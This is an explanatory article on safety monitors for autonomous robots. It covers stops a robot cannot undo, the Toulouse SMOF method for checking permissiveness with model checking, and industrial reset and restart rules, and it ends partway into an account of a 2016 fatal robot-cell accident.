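# Safety stops that a robot cannot undo, and how people restart it

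## What makes a safety stop irreversible

A safety monitor is a component of an autonomous robot that watches for danger and intervenes when it is near, most often by braking the robot or cutting its power. It is separate from the software that runs the robot's mission. Some interventions end on their own and the robot resumes work, but others leave it stopped, often undamaged, until a person resets it, moves it or gives it permission to continue.

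An airport maintenance robot shows how a safety stop can become irreversible. The French company Sterela was developing the four-wheel-drive robot to measure the brightness of runway lights, a job that people otherwise do between about one and four in the morning. Masson (2019) worked out safety rules for it in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, including one that keeps it out of prohibited zones of the airfield. The monitor calculates the robot's distance to the zone and, when that distance falls below a threshold, applies a full stop, the only intervention available for this hazard. The robot halts short of the boundary, as intended, but it is still closer than the threshold allows. Because it cannot move, the condition for the stop stays true. Backing away would be safe, but the full stop blocks movement in every direction. Someone has to go out, move the robot to a permitted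 area and restart it, and the operator may be at the far end of the runway in the dark, with a tablet and no view of the robot.

Masson found this in a model, at a stage when Sterela could still change the design.

### The monitor, the controller and the states of the robot

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from LAAS-CNRS, a Toulouse laboratory of the French national research centre, where Masson also worked. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) defines the monitor as responsible for safety alone and the main controller as responsible for everything else the robot has to do. The monitor has its own sensors, computing and means of acting, so that a fault in the controller does not disable the protection against that fault. The monitor can intervene by forcing a change, as an emergency brake does, or by preventing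 one, as when it locks the wheels of a robot that is already standing still.

In this scheme, a state is a combination of values the monitor can read, such as speed and distance. Designers begin with a condition that must always hold. In an example from Machin and colleagues, a robot must not exceed 3 metres per second, because they assume harm is inevitable above that speed. Any state that breaks the condition is catastrophic. Because braking takes time, the monitor has to act earlier, at 2 metres per second in their example, and the states in between are warning states. The robot always passes through a warning state between a safe state and a catastrophic one, so the monitor must intervene there. In safe states, the monitor does not constrain the controller.

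The runway robot is in a catastrophic state if it is inside the prohibited zone, a warning state if it is in the strip along the zone's edge, and a safe state if it is anywhere else on the airfield. The stranded robot is in a warning state.

### Lost reachability

The literature uses "irreversible" to describe both harm and a monitor's interventions. Machin and colleagues apply it to harm, assuming that once the robot enters a catastrophic state, the damage is immediate and no recovery is possible. Masson also calls an intervention irreversible if it can confine the robot to a subset of its states for the rest of the run.

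Let *s* be the last state before the monitor acts, and *s′* the robot's state after the intervention. Let *R*(*s*) be the set of non-catastrophic states that the robot can reach from *s* without human help. The intervention is irreversible if *R*(*s*) contains a state that *R*(*s′*) does not. Masson's model of the runway robot has two readings: whether the robot is near the zone or far from it, and whether it is moving or stopped. These give four non-catastrophic combinations outside the zone. The robot can reach all four before the stop, but afterward it can no longer reach either of the "far" combinations. Software can find this loss in the model before anyone builds the robot.

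By this definition, a stop is irreversible if the robot needs a person to recover from it, regardless of damage or how much effort the recovery takes. A robot with a full battery and sound motors can lose access to most of its states, while one that dents its bumper in a hard stop and then drives on has lost none. A stop that a bystander could end by pressing a button counts as irreversible, as does one that requires a tow truck.

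### How a stop ends

Many interventions last only as long as their cause. A robot halts when its laser scanner detects something too close, and drives on when the way is clear. The monitor needs a rule for ending such a stop as well as one for starting it. DeROS, a language for writing robot safety rules, produces software that stops a robot whenever it breaks a rule, for instance by coming too near a person. *ROSSMARie*, an extension that Momina Rizwan and colleagues at Lund University published in 2023, adds a check that the violation is over, so that the robot can resume. A pedestrian who walks on is not helping the robot under the definition, because the robot resumes by itself once the cause is gone.

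A latched stop stays in effect after its cause is gone. *Programming for Reliability and Safety in Robotics* (Rizwan, 2024) describes one in DeROS, a motor stop that remains active until an operator resets it by hand. Until then, the robot stays still even if the corridor is empty and the motors have no faults. Designers often want this, and machine-safety rules often require it, so that a person decides when the machine may move again.

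The runway robot's own position causes its stop, so the stop lasts without a latch until someone moves the robot. If the operator cleared the stop from the tablet without moving the robot, the monitor would read the same short distance and stop it again. Robot vacuum cleaners can stop in a similar way. Wilfa's *rvc d4000lin fault messages* lists a fault for a machine that has stopped at a virtual wall or in a forbidden area, and the remedy is for the owner to move it out.

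Some interventions use up or destroy something. A drone that fires its parachute comes down under it and has no such protection again until someone repacks or replaces the canopy. Spacecraft use a similar device, the pyro valve, which a small explosive charge opens or closes once. *Exploiting Safety*, a University of Washington lecture slide on automatic control, gives the pyro valve as its example and states that a controller may take only reversible steps except when repairing a component, because irreversible actions use up nonrenewable resources. It also suggests, with a question mark, that a human should deliberate over such actions first. This advice is sound for a valve on a long mission but does not carry over well to a falling drone, whose monitor has to fire the parachute in less time than a person would need to understand the situation.

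The same physical action can fall under several of these headings. Full braking for a passer-by is a hold, but full braking for a pallet left across the only aisle lasts until a person moves the pallet or the robot, even though the brake, sensor and rule are the same. Whether an intervention is reversible therefore depends on what triggered it and what surrounds the robot at the time, so a designer cannot simply label each type of intervention reversible or irreversible.

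### Rizwan's categories

Rizwan, in *Enhancing robot autonomy*, classifies safety behaviour by what the robot does after it detects a hazard.

| Category | What the robot does | Rizwan's examples | Person needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Changes its behaviour for a while and keeps working | Slowing down; a small detour around a human | No |
| Self-recovering | Takes specific steps to resume its plan or change it | Retracing its latest steps; calculating another route | No |
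| Temporary | Enters a safe state and resumes when the trigger has gone | Full stop on laser-scanner contact until the hazard disappears | No |
| Terminal | Enters a safe state permanently | Stuck in a corridor with no way out; toppled; sensor failure beyond recovery | Yes |

The last column is an inference from Rizwan's definitions. "Temporary" matches the hold that ends with its cause. "Terminal" is much broader, and "permanently" can only mean that the robot cannot recover by itself, since a person can carry a robot out of a corridor, set a toppled one upright or replace a dead sensor, which are very different jobs. The latched stop fits neither category, because it outlasts its trigger but ends when someone presses a button. This gap matters little for Rizwan's aim, which is to have robots recover by themselves wherever they can. It matters more to people planning for the robots that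 cannot, who need to know whether to send an operator with a key or a technician with spare parts.

Rizwan's own trial, a small demonstration with a medicine delivery robot, shows that the same intervention can have different consequences depending on the robot's surroundings. The robot met four hazard points. At two of them, the monitor stopped the robot and sent it back. At one of the two, the planning software found a longer route and the robot completed its task. At the other, the software found no alternative and the task failed.

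### Safety against availability

A monitor that stops all movement prevents most accidents but makes the robot useless. Machin and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose emergency brakes are permanently on. They therefore assess a monitor's permissiveness, the degree to which it lets the robot do its work, as well as its safety. They call the two properties antagonistic.

This follows from the structure of their model, in which an intervention can only remove transitions between states, because it cannot make the machine do something physically impossible. Each new rule therefore leaves the set of reachable states the same or makes it smaller. The designer hopes to remove only the transitions that lead to catastrophe, and how far this succeeds depends on how selective the intervention is. A brake that blocked only movement towards the prohibited zone would protect the zone and still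 let the runway robot back out, whereas the full stop blocks the harmless movements as well.

How disruptive an irreversible stop is depends on where the robot works. Rizwan accepts that an immediate halt is effective for a traditional industrial arm, which does well-defined tasks in a controlled setting. In Rizwan's view, the same policy defeats the purpose of an autonomous robot, because the robot then depends on the operator whose attention it was supposed to save. In *Reflex-plan*, Rizwan, Reichenbach and Krueger (2025) attribute part of the problem to a closed-world assumption, the premise that designers have foreseen everything relevant. A robot that shuts down at every violation will keep shutting down in places where people and objects appear unexpectedly.

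### Why the monitor often has only a full stop

Giving the monitor better tools would make it harder to verify, and designers use a separate monitor because it can be verified. An autonomous robot's main controller is too complex for engineers to verify fully, and the robot's surroundings vary too much for testing to cover them. Designers therefore make a device that is small enough to check responsible for safety. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) counts simplicity among the monitor's key characteristics because high reliability depends on it. It also lists the monitor's many other names, including "safety bag", "guardian agent" and "emergency layer". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) adds that engineers can verify the safety mechanism without considering the robot's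 performance goals, and need not repeat the work each time someone changes the main controller.

Every finer intervention reduces that advantage. The one-directional brake would need to detect reliably which way the robot is about to move relative to the boundary, and to reliably permit some movements while blocking others. Engineers would have to verify both functions. Letting the main controller override the monitor whenever it calculates that a movement is safe would not solve the problem, because a faulty controller could then switch off the protection against its own faults.

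Sterela's robot also had to allow for emergency landings, when an aircraft may need the runway at once. The engineers first planned for the robot to drive itself clear. Masson's analysis ruled this out because they would have had to certify the navigation, the sensors, the actuators and the battery charge. The robot cannot measure its charge precisely, so it might run flat halfway off the runway. Instead, the robot regularly reports its position over a trustworthy link. As soon as the link fails, the monitor stops the robot completely, and the operator goes and fetches it. The designers preferred a stop that needs a person because they could not guarantee that the robot would clear the runway by itself.

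A monitor can do more than stop a machine and still be fairly simple. Aircraft need monitors like this because they cannot stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only one well-understood manoeuvre, and the engineers had strong reasons to build and verify it. The incentive is weaker for wheeled machines, because a full stop is nearly always available and usually looks safe. Masson writes that shutting down the robot is, in most cases, the main recovery action a monitor has. The same is true of most electronic safety systems, but a robot may be far from anyone who could restart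 it.

The Toulouse group has addressed this problem explicitly since 2014, when Machin and colleagues made permissiveness a formal requirement in a monitor's specification, alongside safety. Their standard example is that a mobile robot must always be able to reach a state in which its speed is not zero. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* explains that existing monitors used a very limited set of interventions, such as an irreversible power cut, and that the group wanted rules that could also use temporary ones, which the monitor switches on and off as the robot's state changes. The group has since applied the method to a manufacturing robot from Kuka, a livestock-feeding robot from Kuhn and Sterela's runway machine.

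## Checking on a model whether a safety rule leaves the robot stuck

The Toulouse group's method is the Safety Monitoring Framework, or SMOF. Engineers describe one hazard at a time in a small model and list what the monitor can do about it. A program then searches for rules that keep the robot out of every catastrophic state but still let it reach the states it needs. In the framework's main paper, *SMOF* (2018), Machin and five co-authors wrote that such rules are crucial to a monitor but that there had been little research on how to specify them. A designer who picks rules by hand normally checks that the robot stops in time, but may not check where it can go afterwards.

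### From a hazard to a rule

SMOF begins with a hazard analysis called HAZOP-UML, which starts from diagrams of the messages that pass between the robot and its operator. The analyst applies guide words such as "no" or "other than" to each message to work out how it could go wrong. For the runway robot, Masson applied "other than" to the message with which the operator loads the map. The operator could load the wrong map, and the robot could then plan a route through a prohibited zone. This led to recommendations to mark the zones so that the robot can detect them even with a wrong map, and to have the monitor track the robot's distance from them.

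The whole exercise produced 1,623 possible deviations. Of these, 226 had a meaningful interpretation and 97 could cause harm, and Masson condensed them into ten hazards. Operating rules cover five of the hazards, for example by having the control tower confirm which runway the robot will work on, and the mechanical design covers one. The monitor covers the other four: excessive speed, a robot that nobody can get off the runway, movement into a prohibited zone, and collision. An earlier list on LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* page has five rules for the monitor, including one against falling. In the thesis, the operators are responsible for falls during loading and unloading.

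Engineers then rewrite each hazard as a safety invariant, a condition on the monitor's readings that must always hold, such as "the speed is below the maximum". They divide each reading into a few classes. For speed, class 0 is below the safety margin, class 1 is within it, and class 2 is at or above the maximum. The width of the margin comes from a worst-case calculation that accounts for the robot's physics and the time the monitor needs to detect the problem and react.

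The model also has to describe how the readings change when no monitor intervenes. By default, SMOF allows a change from any state to any other, and the engineer removes the changes that are physically impossible. For example, speed cannot go from class 0 to class 2 without passing through class 1. The model allows no changes out of a catastrophic state. SMOF then lists as warning states all those from which the robot could enter a catastrophic state in one step.

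Each intervention has preconditions and an effect, which is a constraint that removes some possible changes of state. A static precondition concerns the state in which the monitor acts. For example, the monitor can keep an arm from extending only while the arm is still folded. A sequential precondition concerns the state just before that one. For example, brakes reliably prevent excessive speed only if the robot has just entered the margin below the maximum speed. A robot that has been in the margin for a while could be barely below the maximum when the brakes come on.

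A rule assigns one or more interventions to a warning state, and a complete set of rules for one invariant is a strategy. SMOF arranges the candidate strategies as a tree and drops whole branches that cannot work. It tests candidates with NuSMV, a model checker, which goes through all the states a model can reach to determine whether a given property holds.

The search has three modes. Two are thorough, so if they find nothing, the model has no suitable strategy. The fast mode skips candidates and can miss a strategy that exists. Large models make the search harder. The runway robot's collision rule had 94 warning states, too many for a thorough search to finish in a realistic time, so Masson wrote that rule by hand and used NuSMV only to check it.

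Once every invariant has a strategy, the engineers merge the models and check that no two rules require incompatible interventions at the same moment, such as braking and accelerating. They also recheck which states the robot can reach, because a stop triggered by one rule can cut off states that were reachable in another rule's model. The runway robot's four strategies passed this test.

### Reachability as a formula

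SMOF uses Computation Tree Logic (CTL) to express its requirements. CTL represents possible futures as a tree in which each state may have several successors, and a path follows one successor at each step. A CTL operator has two letters. The first is A ("on all paths") or E ("on at least one path"), and the second is G ("in every state along the path") or F ("in some state along the path").

| Property | Formula | Meaning |
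|---|---|---|
| Safety | AG(not catastrophic) | No path ever contains a catastrophic state |
| Simple permissiveness | EF(*s*) | From its starting state, the robot can reach *s* |
| Universal permissiveness | AG(EF(*s*)) | From every state it can get into, the robot can still reach *s* |

SMOF writes a permissiveness formula for each non-catastrophic state *s*, and by default it requires the universal version for all of them.

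The states can be pictured as points and the possible changes as arrows. If a strategy is safe and universally permissive, a chain of arrows leads from any non-catastrophic state to any other. No intervention can then be irreversible, because the robot can reach the same states after it as before. Simple permissiveness does not guarantee this, because it allows states that have arrows leading in but none leading out.

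Both versions concern what is possible. EF(*s*) is true if a path to *s* exists, even if the robot's main controller never takes it.

### A brake that ends its own cause

The speed rule for the runway robot has the smallest model in Masson's thesis. It has one reading, the speed *v*, and three states: 0 (safe), 1 (warning) and 2 (catastrophic). The monitor's only intervention is the brake, which keeps the speed class from rising in the next step if the robot was in state 0 just before the monitor applied it.

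Without a monitor, the robot can accelerate from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. SMOF finds only one strategy, which is to brake whenever *v* = 1. This removes the transition from 1 to 2, so from 1 the robot can only stay in the margin or slow down to 0. Once it reaches 0, the monitor releases the brake, and the robot can enter the margin again as often as its controller commands. Each of the two non-catastrophic states is reachable from the other, so AG(EF(*v* = 0)) and AG(EF(*v* = 1)) both hold.

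The brake in the model is weaker than a real one because it only keeps the speed from rising. The model therefore contains a path on which the robot brakes forever without leaving the margin. The formulas still hold, because EF requires only one path that leads out. A real brake makes the robot take that path, because it pushes the reading that triggered it back towards the safe side.

### A full stop that preserves its own cause

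The rule for prohibited zones needs two readings, distance and motion. The distance *d* is 2 when the robot is far from the zone, 1 when it is close and 0 when it is inside. The motion *v* is 1 when the robot is moving and 0 when it is stationary. Masson could not model a full stop with distance alone, because a robot driving parallel to the boundary also keeps a constant distance.

Three distances and two kinds of motion give six states. The last column shows where the robot can go when the monitor applies a full stop in both warning states.

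| Distance | Motion | Kind of state | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (far) | Stopped | Safe | The robot stays there or starts moving |
| 2 (far) | Moving | Safe | It drives on, stops or comes close to the zone |
| 1 (close) | Moving | Warning | It comes to a halt at distance 1 |
| 1 (close) | Stopped | Warning | It stays there |
| 0 (inside) | Moving | Catastrophic | The robot never gets here |
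| 0 (inside) | Stopped | Catastrophic | The robot never gets here |

A stationary robot close to the zone is in a warning state because it could start up and cross the boundary within one step of the model. The monitor has one intervention and there are two warning states, which gives four possible strategies, few enough to check by hand. A moving robot can drive into the zone if the monitor never intervenes or intervenes only when the robot is already stationary. If the monitor intervenes only when the robot is moving, it halts the robot and then releases it, and the robot can start again in the wrong direction. The only safe strategy is therefore to apply a full stop in both states.

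With that strategy, however, the stop holds the robot at *d* = 1. No path leads from "close and stopped" to either of the "far" states, so AG(EF(*d* = 2 and *v* = 0)) and AG(EF(*d* = 2 and *v* = 1)) are both false. The formula for "close and moving" is also false. The only safe candidate therefore fails universal permissiveness, and SMOF returns no solution.

Masson then relaxed the requirement to simple permissiveness, and SMOF returned the full stop in both warning states. Suppose the robot starts stationary and far from the zone, drives off, comes close to the boundary and halts. This one journey passes through all four non-catastrophic states, so it satisfies the EF formula for each of them, even though it leaves the robot stranded.

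Nothing in the model represents a rescue. Masson inferred the need for one from the missing paths.

### Why simple permissiveness is too blunt

Simple permissiveness puts no condition on what the robot can do after an intervention. SMOF also relaxes the requirement for every state at once. Masson points out that an engineer then cannot tell whether a strategy makes one state hard to return to or all of them. With six states, the engineer can check by drawing the graph, but this is impractical with dozens of warning states.

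Universal permissiveness has the opposite fault, in that it can reject a safe strategy that never leaves the robot stuck. This happens with a rule for Kuka's manufacturing robot, a mobile platform with an arm that must not be extended when the platform is above a speed limit. Suppose that the monitor can only brake, and does so whenever the speed enters the margin. The robot can still drive, stop, and extend or fold its arm, but it can no longer exceed the limit with its arm folded, which would have been harmless. SMOF rejects the strategy because the robot cannot reach that non-catastrophic state. Relaxing the requirement to simple permissiveness does not help, because the robot cannot reach the state from its starting point either.

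Put side by side, the three strategies show how poorly the two standard requirements pick out a stranded robot.

| Strategy | Universal permissiveness | Simple permissiveness | Does the robot get stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway robot: brake at excessive speed | Holds | Holds | No |
| Runway robot: full stop near a prohibited zone | Fails | Holds | Yes |
| Kuka robot: brake near the speed limit, whatever the arm's position | Fails | Fails | No |

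The simple permissiveness check accepts a strategy that leaves the robot stuck and rejects another that does not. The universal permissiveness check catches every case where the robot gets stuck, but it also flags states that nobody wants the robot to be in.

Masson wrote a diagnosis program to tell these cases apart. It takes a safe strategy that SMOF has rejected and checks the formula for each state separately. This yields a list of the states that the robot can never reach and another of those that it can reach at first but may lose later. The program then looks for the intervention responsible. For a warning state *w*, an intervention *i* and a lost state *s*, it checks the formula

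EF(*w* and *i*) ⇒ EF(*w* and *i* and EX(EF(*s*)))

where EX means "in at least one possible next state". In words, if the robot can ever be in state *w* with intervention *i* active, then it must be possible to go on from there and reach *s*. The formula starts counting at the next step because every state trivially reaches itself. Without that step, the program would overlook that a robot moving close to the zone, once halted, cannot get back to moving there.

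For the zone rule, the program lists three lost states out of four. A second program, which simplifies logical expressions, reduces the result to one line: there is no path from "close, with the full stop active" to "far" or to "close and moving". The robot can always reach the remaining state, "close and stopped", but cannot leave it. For the Kuka robot, the same diagnosis lists a single lost state, high speed with a folded arm. An engineer can tell from these results that the zone rule leaves the robot in need of rescue, while the Kuka robot only has a speed limit.

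### Requiring only the states that the work needs

According to LAAS-CNRS, when SMOF finds no solution the cause is often the generic requirement, which is very demanding. Masson's alternative is custom permissiveness. The engineer names the functions that the robot must keep and writes a condition for each, *req*, that describes the states in which the robot performs it. For a robot that has to travel, *req* might be "the speed is at least the minimum cruising speed". The requirement then becomes

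AG(EF(*req*))

The formula requires that from every state the robot can get into, it can reach at least one state in which *req* is true. This is weaker than universal permissiveness, because the formula holds if the robot can always get back to one particular cruising state, even if the strategy cuts off all the others.

Some robots have to enter warning states to do their job, so the check cannot always ignore those states and require only the safe ones, although that would be simpler. The runway robot, for example, measures lamps by driving very close to them, and its collision rule treats that position as a warning state. Someone who knows the robot's job must therefore decide which states matter.

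The functions have their own model because they divide the readings at different points from the safety model. The speeds that matter for safety are the maximum and the margin below it, while travel uses the cruising speed. An additional variable links the two divisions so that the models cannot contradict each other about the speed. The engineer writes the conditions, and SMOF translates them into CTL.

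For the Kuka robot, Masson defined four functions: cruising, moving slowly or standing still, extending the arm, and folding it. Under the generic requirement, SMOF had found only one strategy, which needed a reliable arm lock as well as brakes. With the four functions, it found a second strategy that uses only the brakes. This strategy prevents the robot from exceeding the speed limit with its arm folded, but none of the four functions requires it to do so. The manufacturer could therefore do without the arm lock.

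Masson gave the runway robot two functions for the zone rule, "move" and "stop", and SMOF again found no strategy. The diagnosis was that no path leads from "close, with the full stop active" to "move". Custom permissiveness thus rejects the full stop for the right reason, and the result shows that the robot would lose the "move" function.

If no better intervention is available, the engineer has to give something up. Masson offers three ways of doing so:

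- The engineer can settle for less of the function, so that "move" becomes "move slowly". Formally, a looser condition *req′* replaces *req*, and every state that satisfies *req* also satisfies *req′*. This takes the most work because the engineer has to model the function again.
- The engineer can relax the requirement for one function from AG(EF(*req*)) to EF(*req*). The robot has the function until the monitor intervenes and may then lose it for good. The other functions keep their full protection.
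- The engineer can delete the function from the requirements, for instance by accepting that the robot will not handle objects while it moves. If even this function turns out to be incompatible with safety, the engineers may want to go back to the hazard analysis and change the design or the operating rules.

A configuration file records the choice for each function, with 0 for full protection, 1 for the relaxed requirement and 2 for deletion. For the zone rule, Masson set "move" to 1 and left "stop" at 0. SMOF then returned the same strategy it had found under simple permissiveness.

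With either route to this strategy, the robot halts at the same place on the airfield and the same operator has to fetch it. Under simple permissiveness, the engineer turns off a general requirement and learns little about the consequences. The custom version requires someone to write in the file that the robot may lose the ability to move after an intervention. Anyone who later plans the robot's operation can find that line and arrange for an operator.

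Masson also argues that the loss is acceptable because a controller that works properly should not bring the robot this close to a prohibited zone. When this happens, the engineers can suspect a malfunction, and it makes sense to keep the robot stopped. This is convincing as long as normal routes stay well clear of the margin. If the margin is wide and lamps stand inside it, a working robot will trigger the stop too, and the operator will have to fetch it.

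Custom permissiveness covers only the functions on the engineer's list. With only "move" and "stop" on the list, a monitor could pass the check even if it never let the robot leave a strip along the zone's boundary. Both formulas would hold because the robot could always move and always stop, but it could not measure any more lamps on the rest of the airfield. To catch this, an engineer has to add "far from the zone" as a function.

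### Supervisors that do not block, and monitors that can only halt

Control theorists had a similar requirement by the 1980s. In the supervisory control theory of Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham, a supervisor observes the events that occur in a machine and can disable some of them. The designer marks the states that count as completed work. A supervisor is nonblocking if the machine can reach a marked state from every state it can get into under supervision.

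This is written in CTL as AG(EF(*marked*)), the same form as custom permissiveness. But a nonblocking supervisor only has to preserve a path to any one of the marked states, whereas Masson writes a separate formula for each function. The result depends heavily on which states the designer marks. The full stop near the zone is blocking if the only marked state is "back at the base", but if the designer marks every stationary state, a robot stranded at the edge of the runway counts as having finished its work.

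Supervisory control theory is a way of generating a correct controller, and Masson classes it among the methods for preventing faults. SMOF instead adds an independent monitor to a controller that may already be faulty.

Research on computer security offers another comparison. In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that monitors that watch a running program, and can only halt it before it takes a forbidden step, can enforce only safety properties, which rule out some bad event. They cannot ensure that a program eventually does something useful, because a halted program does nothing more. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later described edit automata, monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert others. These monitors can correct the program and let it continue, and they can enforce some properties that halting cannot.

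The full stop near the zone resembles halting, since it ends the robot's run. The brake at excessive speed is closer to editing, because the monitor overrides the command to accelerate and the mission continues. A software monitor can wait until the last step before a violation, but a robot needs distance to brake, so its monitor has to act earlier and will halt some robots that were about to turn away by themselves. The monitor also cannot delete a movement that the robot has already made. Masson therefore notes that correcting a sequence of events is not always suitable for machines that react continuously to their surroundings, and prefers rules that prevent dangerous combinations of readings.

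### Time, probability and people

The steps in a SMOF model have no duration. Engineers use time to calculate the margins, but the search for a strategy does not use it. A path back to work satisfies AG(EF(*req*)) whether it takes two seconds or several hours, and even if the robot never follows it. A robot whose monitor passes every check can still get stuck because its own navigation software finds no acceptable route.

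The model has no probabilities, so an intervention always works if its preconditions hold, and a stop that will occur once a year looks the same as one that will occur every night. The search also ignores how disruptive an intervention is. Masson calls this a limitation because an emergency brake that brings out an operator reduces the robot's autonomy more than a soft brake after which it can drive on. Masson proposes scoring each intervention by how disruptive it is and having the program look for the least disruptive strategy that is still safe and permissive. Masson also suggests combining interventions. The monitor would first try one that may fail but keeps the robot autonomous, such as calculating a new route, and would fall back on a guaranteed stop. This search might need a model checker that can handle probabilities.

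The model also leaves out people, which helps engineers find irreversible stops. Suppose an engineer added a step to the zone model in which an operator carries the robot from "close" to "far" and restarts it. The state "close and stopped" would then have a path out, so universal permissiveness would hold. SMOF would accept the full stop at the first attempt, even though someone would still have to cross the airfield at night to restart the robot.

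The omission matters more once the engineers decide to accept the stop. The model does not specify how long the operator will take, whether the operator may enter the runway at that moment, or exactly where the robot should go. The hazard analysis for the runway robot lists "operator unavailable" among its ten hazards, but Masson left it and four others to operating rules, outside the monitor's scope.

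## Why machine-safety rules lock a stopped robot until a person resets it

SMOF treats it as a defect if a robot cannot get back to work after a stop. But safety rules for factory machinery often require an industrial robot to stay still after a stop until someone resets it, even if the danger lasted only a second.

Machine-safety rules require a person to reset a stopped robot because the sensors that guard a robot cell can miss someone inside it. A robot cell is the fenced enclosure in which industrial robots weld, lift or assemble parts. The fence needs openings, and a common safeguard for an opening is a light curtain, a row of invisible beams between two posts. When someone breaks a beam, the control system stops the robots. But the beams cover only the opening, so once the person has walked through it into the cell, the curtain sends the same signal as when the cell is empty. A robot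 that restarted on that signal could kill the person inside.

A SMOF model would represent the light curtain as a reading with two values, "broken" and "clear". The reading can be "clear" whether the cell is empty or occupied, so the monitor lacks the information to restart the robot safely. A latched stop therefore treats the cell as occupied until a person has checked it.

### From the trip to the restart

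A stop at a light curtain typically runs like this:

1. **Trip.** Someone breaks a beam.
2. **Stop.** The control system halts the robot before the person can reach it. Engineers place the curtain far enough away to allow for the robot's stopping time and a person's walking speed.
3. **Latch.** The stop command stays in force after the beams are clear.
4. **Check.** Someone makes sure that the cell is empty and that the safeguards work.
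5. **Reset.** That person presses a button outside the cell, at a place with a view into it. The robot still does not move.
6. **Start.** A separate command sets the robot going.

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, sets the requirements for the reset. The reset must be a deliberate action, made with its own manually operated device, and it may work only if all safety functions and safeguards are in order. It must not set anything in motion and only enables the control system to accept a start command.

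The standard also covers when the reset button takes effect. PLCnext's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* explains, for one piece of control software, that the reset must respond to the falling edge of the signal, which comes when the operator releases the button. If the system reset itself for as long as the signal was on, a jammed or wedged button would cancel every stop as soon as it began.

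The reset button has to be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see whether anyone is inside. If a machine in a large cell hides part of the floor, the standard calls for a special procedure. For example, the operator may have to press one button inside the cell and then a second one outside within a limited time. To reach the first button, the operator has to walk to the hidden part of the cell.

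The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets similar safety requirements for new machinery. It will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 changed how the regulation will deal with artificial intelligence but not when it will apply. Under the regulation, an operator at any control position must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone. Otherwise, the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal early enough for people to leave or prevent the start.

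### How a robot stops and how the stop ends

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors and other actuators afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts the power at once, and the machine comes to rest without control over its movement | Off |
| 1 | The control system uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it | Off |
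| 2 | The control system brings the machine to a controlled halt | On |

Whether a stop latches does not depend on its category, which describes only how the machine stops. A robot can remain powered after a category 2 stop, for example, and still need a reset. But the category can affect how much work a restart takes. Omron's *Techman Robot Safety Manual*, which covers a make of robot arm, instructs users to reboot the whole system after a category 0 stop.

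Whether a person must end the stop depends on what triggered it. ISO 10218, the industrial robot safety standard last revised in 2025, distinguishes emergency stops from protective stops.

| | Emergency stop | Protective stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person presses a button | Usually a safeguard, such as a light curtain or a gate switch |
| How often | Rarely | Anywhere from rarely to every working cycle |
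| Reset | By hand only | By hand or automatic |

A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops for machinery in general. It allows only stop categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the power off. The stop command stays in force until someone releases the device by hand, and the release must not restart the machine. Under the EU regulation, too, releasing the device may only permit a restart, not trigger one.

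An emergency stop has to latch because the button signals only that someone pressed it. They may have pressed it because of smoke, a scream or a trapped sleeve, and the robot may have no sensor for any of these, so the control system cannot determine whether the danger is over. Omron tells users to confirm that no hazardous conditions remain before they release the button. The button also works only if someone notices the danger in time, which is why ABB's *Safety manual for robot* warns against using it in place of safeguards.

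Whoever designs the installation chooses whether a protective stop is latched or temporary. Depending on its settings, a Techman arm stopped by an external safeguard either resumes automatically or waits until someone presses the play button. Two factories using the same arm and sensor can therefore have different kinds of stop.

### When a machine may restart by itself

The EU regulation generally allows a machine to start only when someone deliberately operates a control. This also applies to restarting after a stoppage, whatever the cause. However, a machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. ISO 13849-1 likewise requires a manual reset only where the risk assessment indicates one.

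A machine can safely restart automatically only if its sensor keeps detecting a person for as long as that person is in danger. If a light curtain stands so close to the machine that nobody fits between the two, anyone within reach of the moving parts is still breaking a beam. An operator who loads parts through such a curtain can therefore withdraw both hands and let the machine carry on. If the curtain is a metre further out, a person can stand behind it undetected, and the automatic restart becomes dangerous.

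The exception applies to driverless trucks in warehouses and factories. Their safety standard, ISO 3691-4, lets a truck that has stopped for a person in its path restart by itself once the path is clear. The truck's onboard scanner keeps monitoring the floor ahead while it waits. If every such stop latched, someone would have to reset a truck each time a worker crossed an aisle. A person still has to reset the truck after an emergency stop.

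An event unrelated to the original danger can also restart a machine. The regulation requires that a machine not start unexpectedly when its power supply or network connection returns after an interruption. Without this rule, a robot that stopped in a power cut could start beside the electrician who had just repaired the supply.

### The death of Regina Elsea

Regina Elsea, 20, had worked for about three months as a machine operator at Ajin USA, which makes parts for Hyundai and Kia in Cusseta, Alabama. On 18 June 2016, she went into a robot cell to help clear a sensor fault. A robot started and crushed her against another piece of equipment, and she died the next day.

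The most detailed account is *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a February 2023 ruling by Judge John Gatto of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), the US body that hears employers' challenges to safety citations. The robots on the line welded car dashboards. Dust from the welding settled on the metal sensors that detected whether a part was in place, and the operators had to wipe the sensors clean by hand. They could reach some from the front of a cell by leaning through a light curtain, which protected them. To reach others, they had to go inside the cell, where the light curtains did not protect them. Elsea was trying to clear one of the sensors inside the cell.

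Ajin's written procedure for entering the cell required the operator to put the robots on hold, switch the control panel to manual and open the gate at the back. An electrical interlock deactivated the robots while the gate was open. Everyone who entered then had to hang a personal padlock on the gate. The gate could not close, and the robots could not start, until everyone had come out and removed their padlocks.

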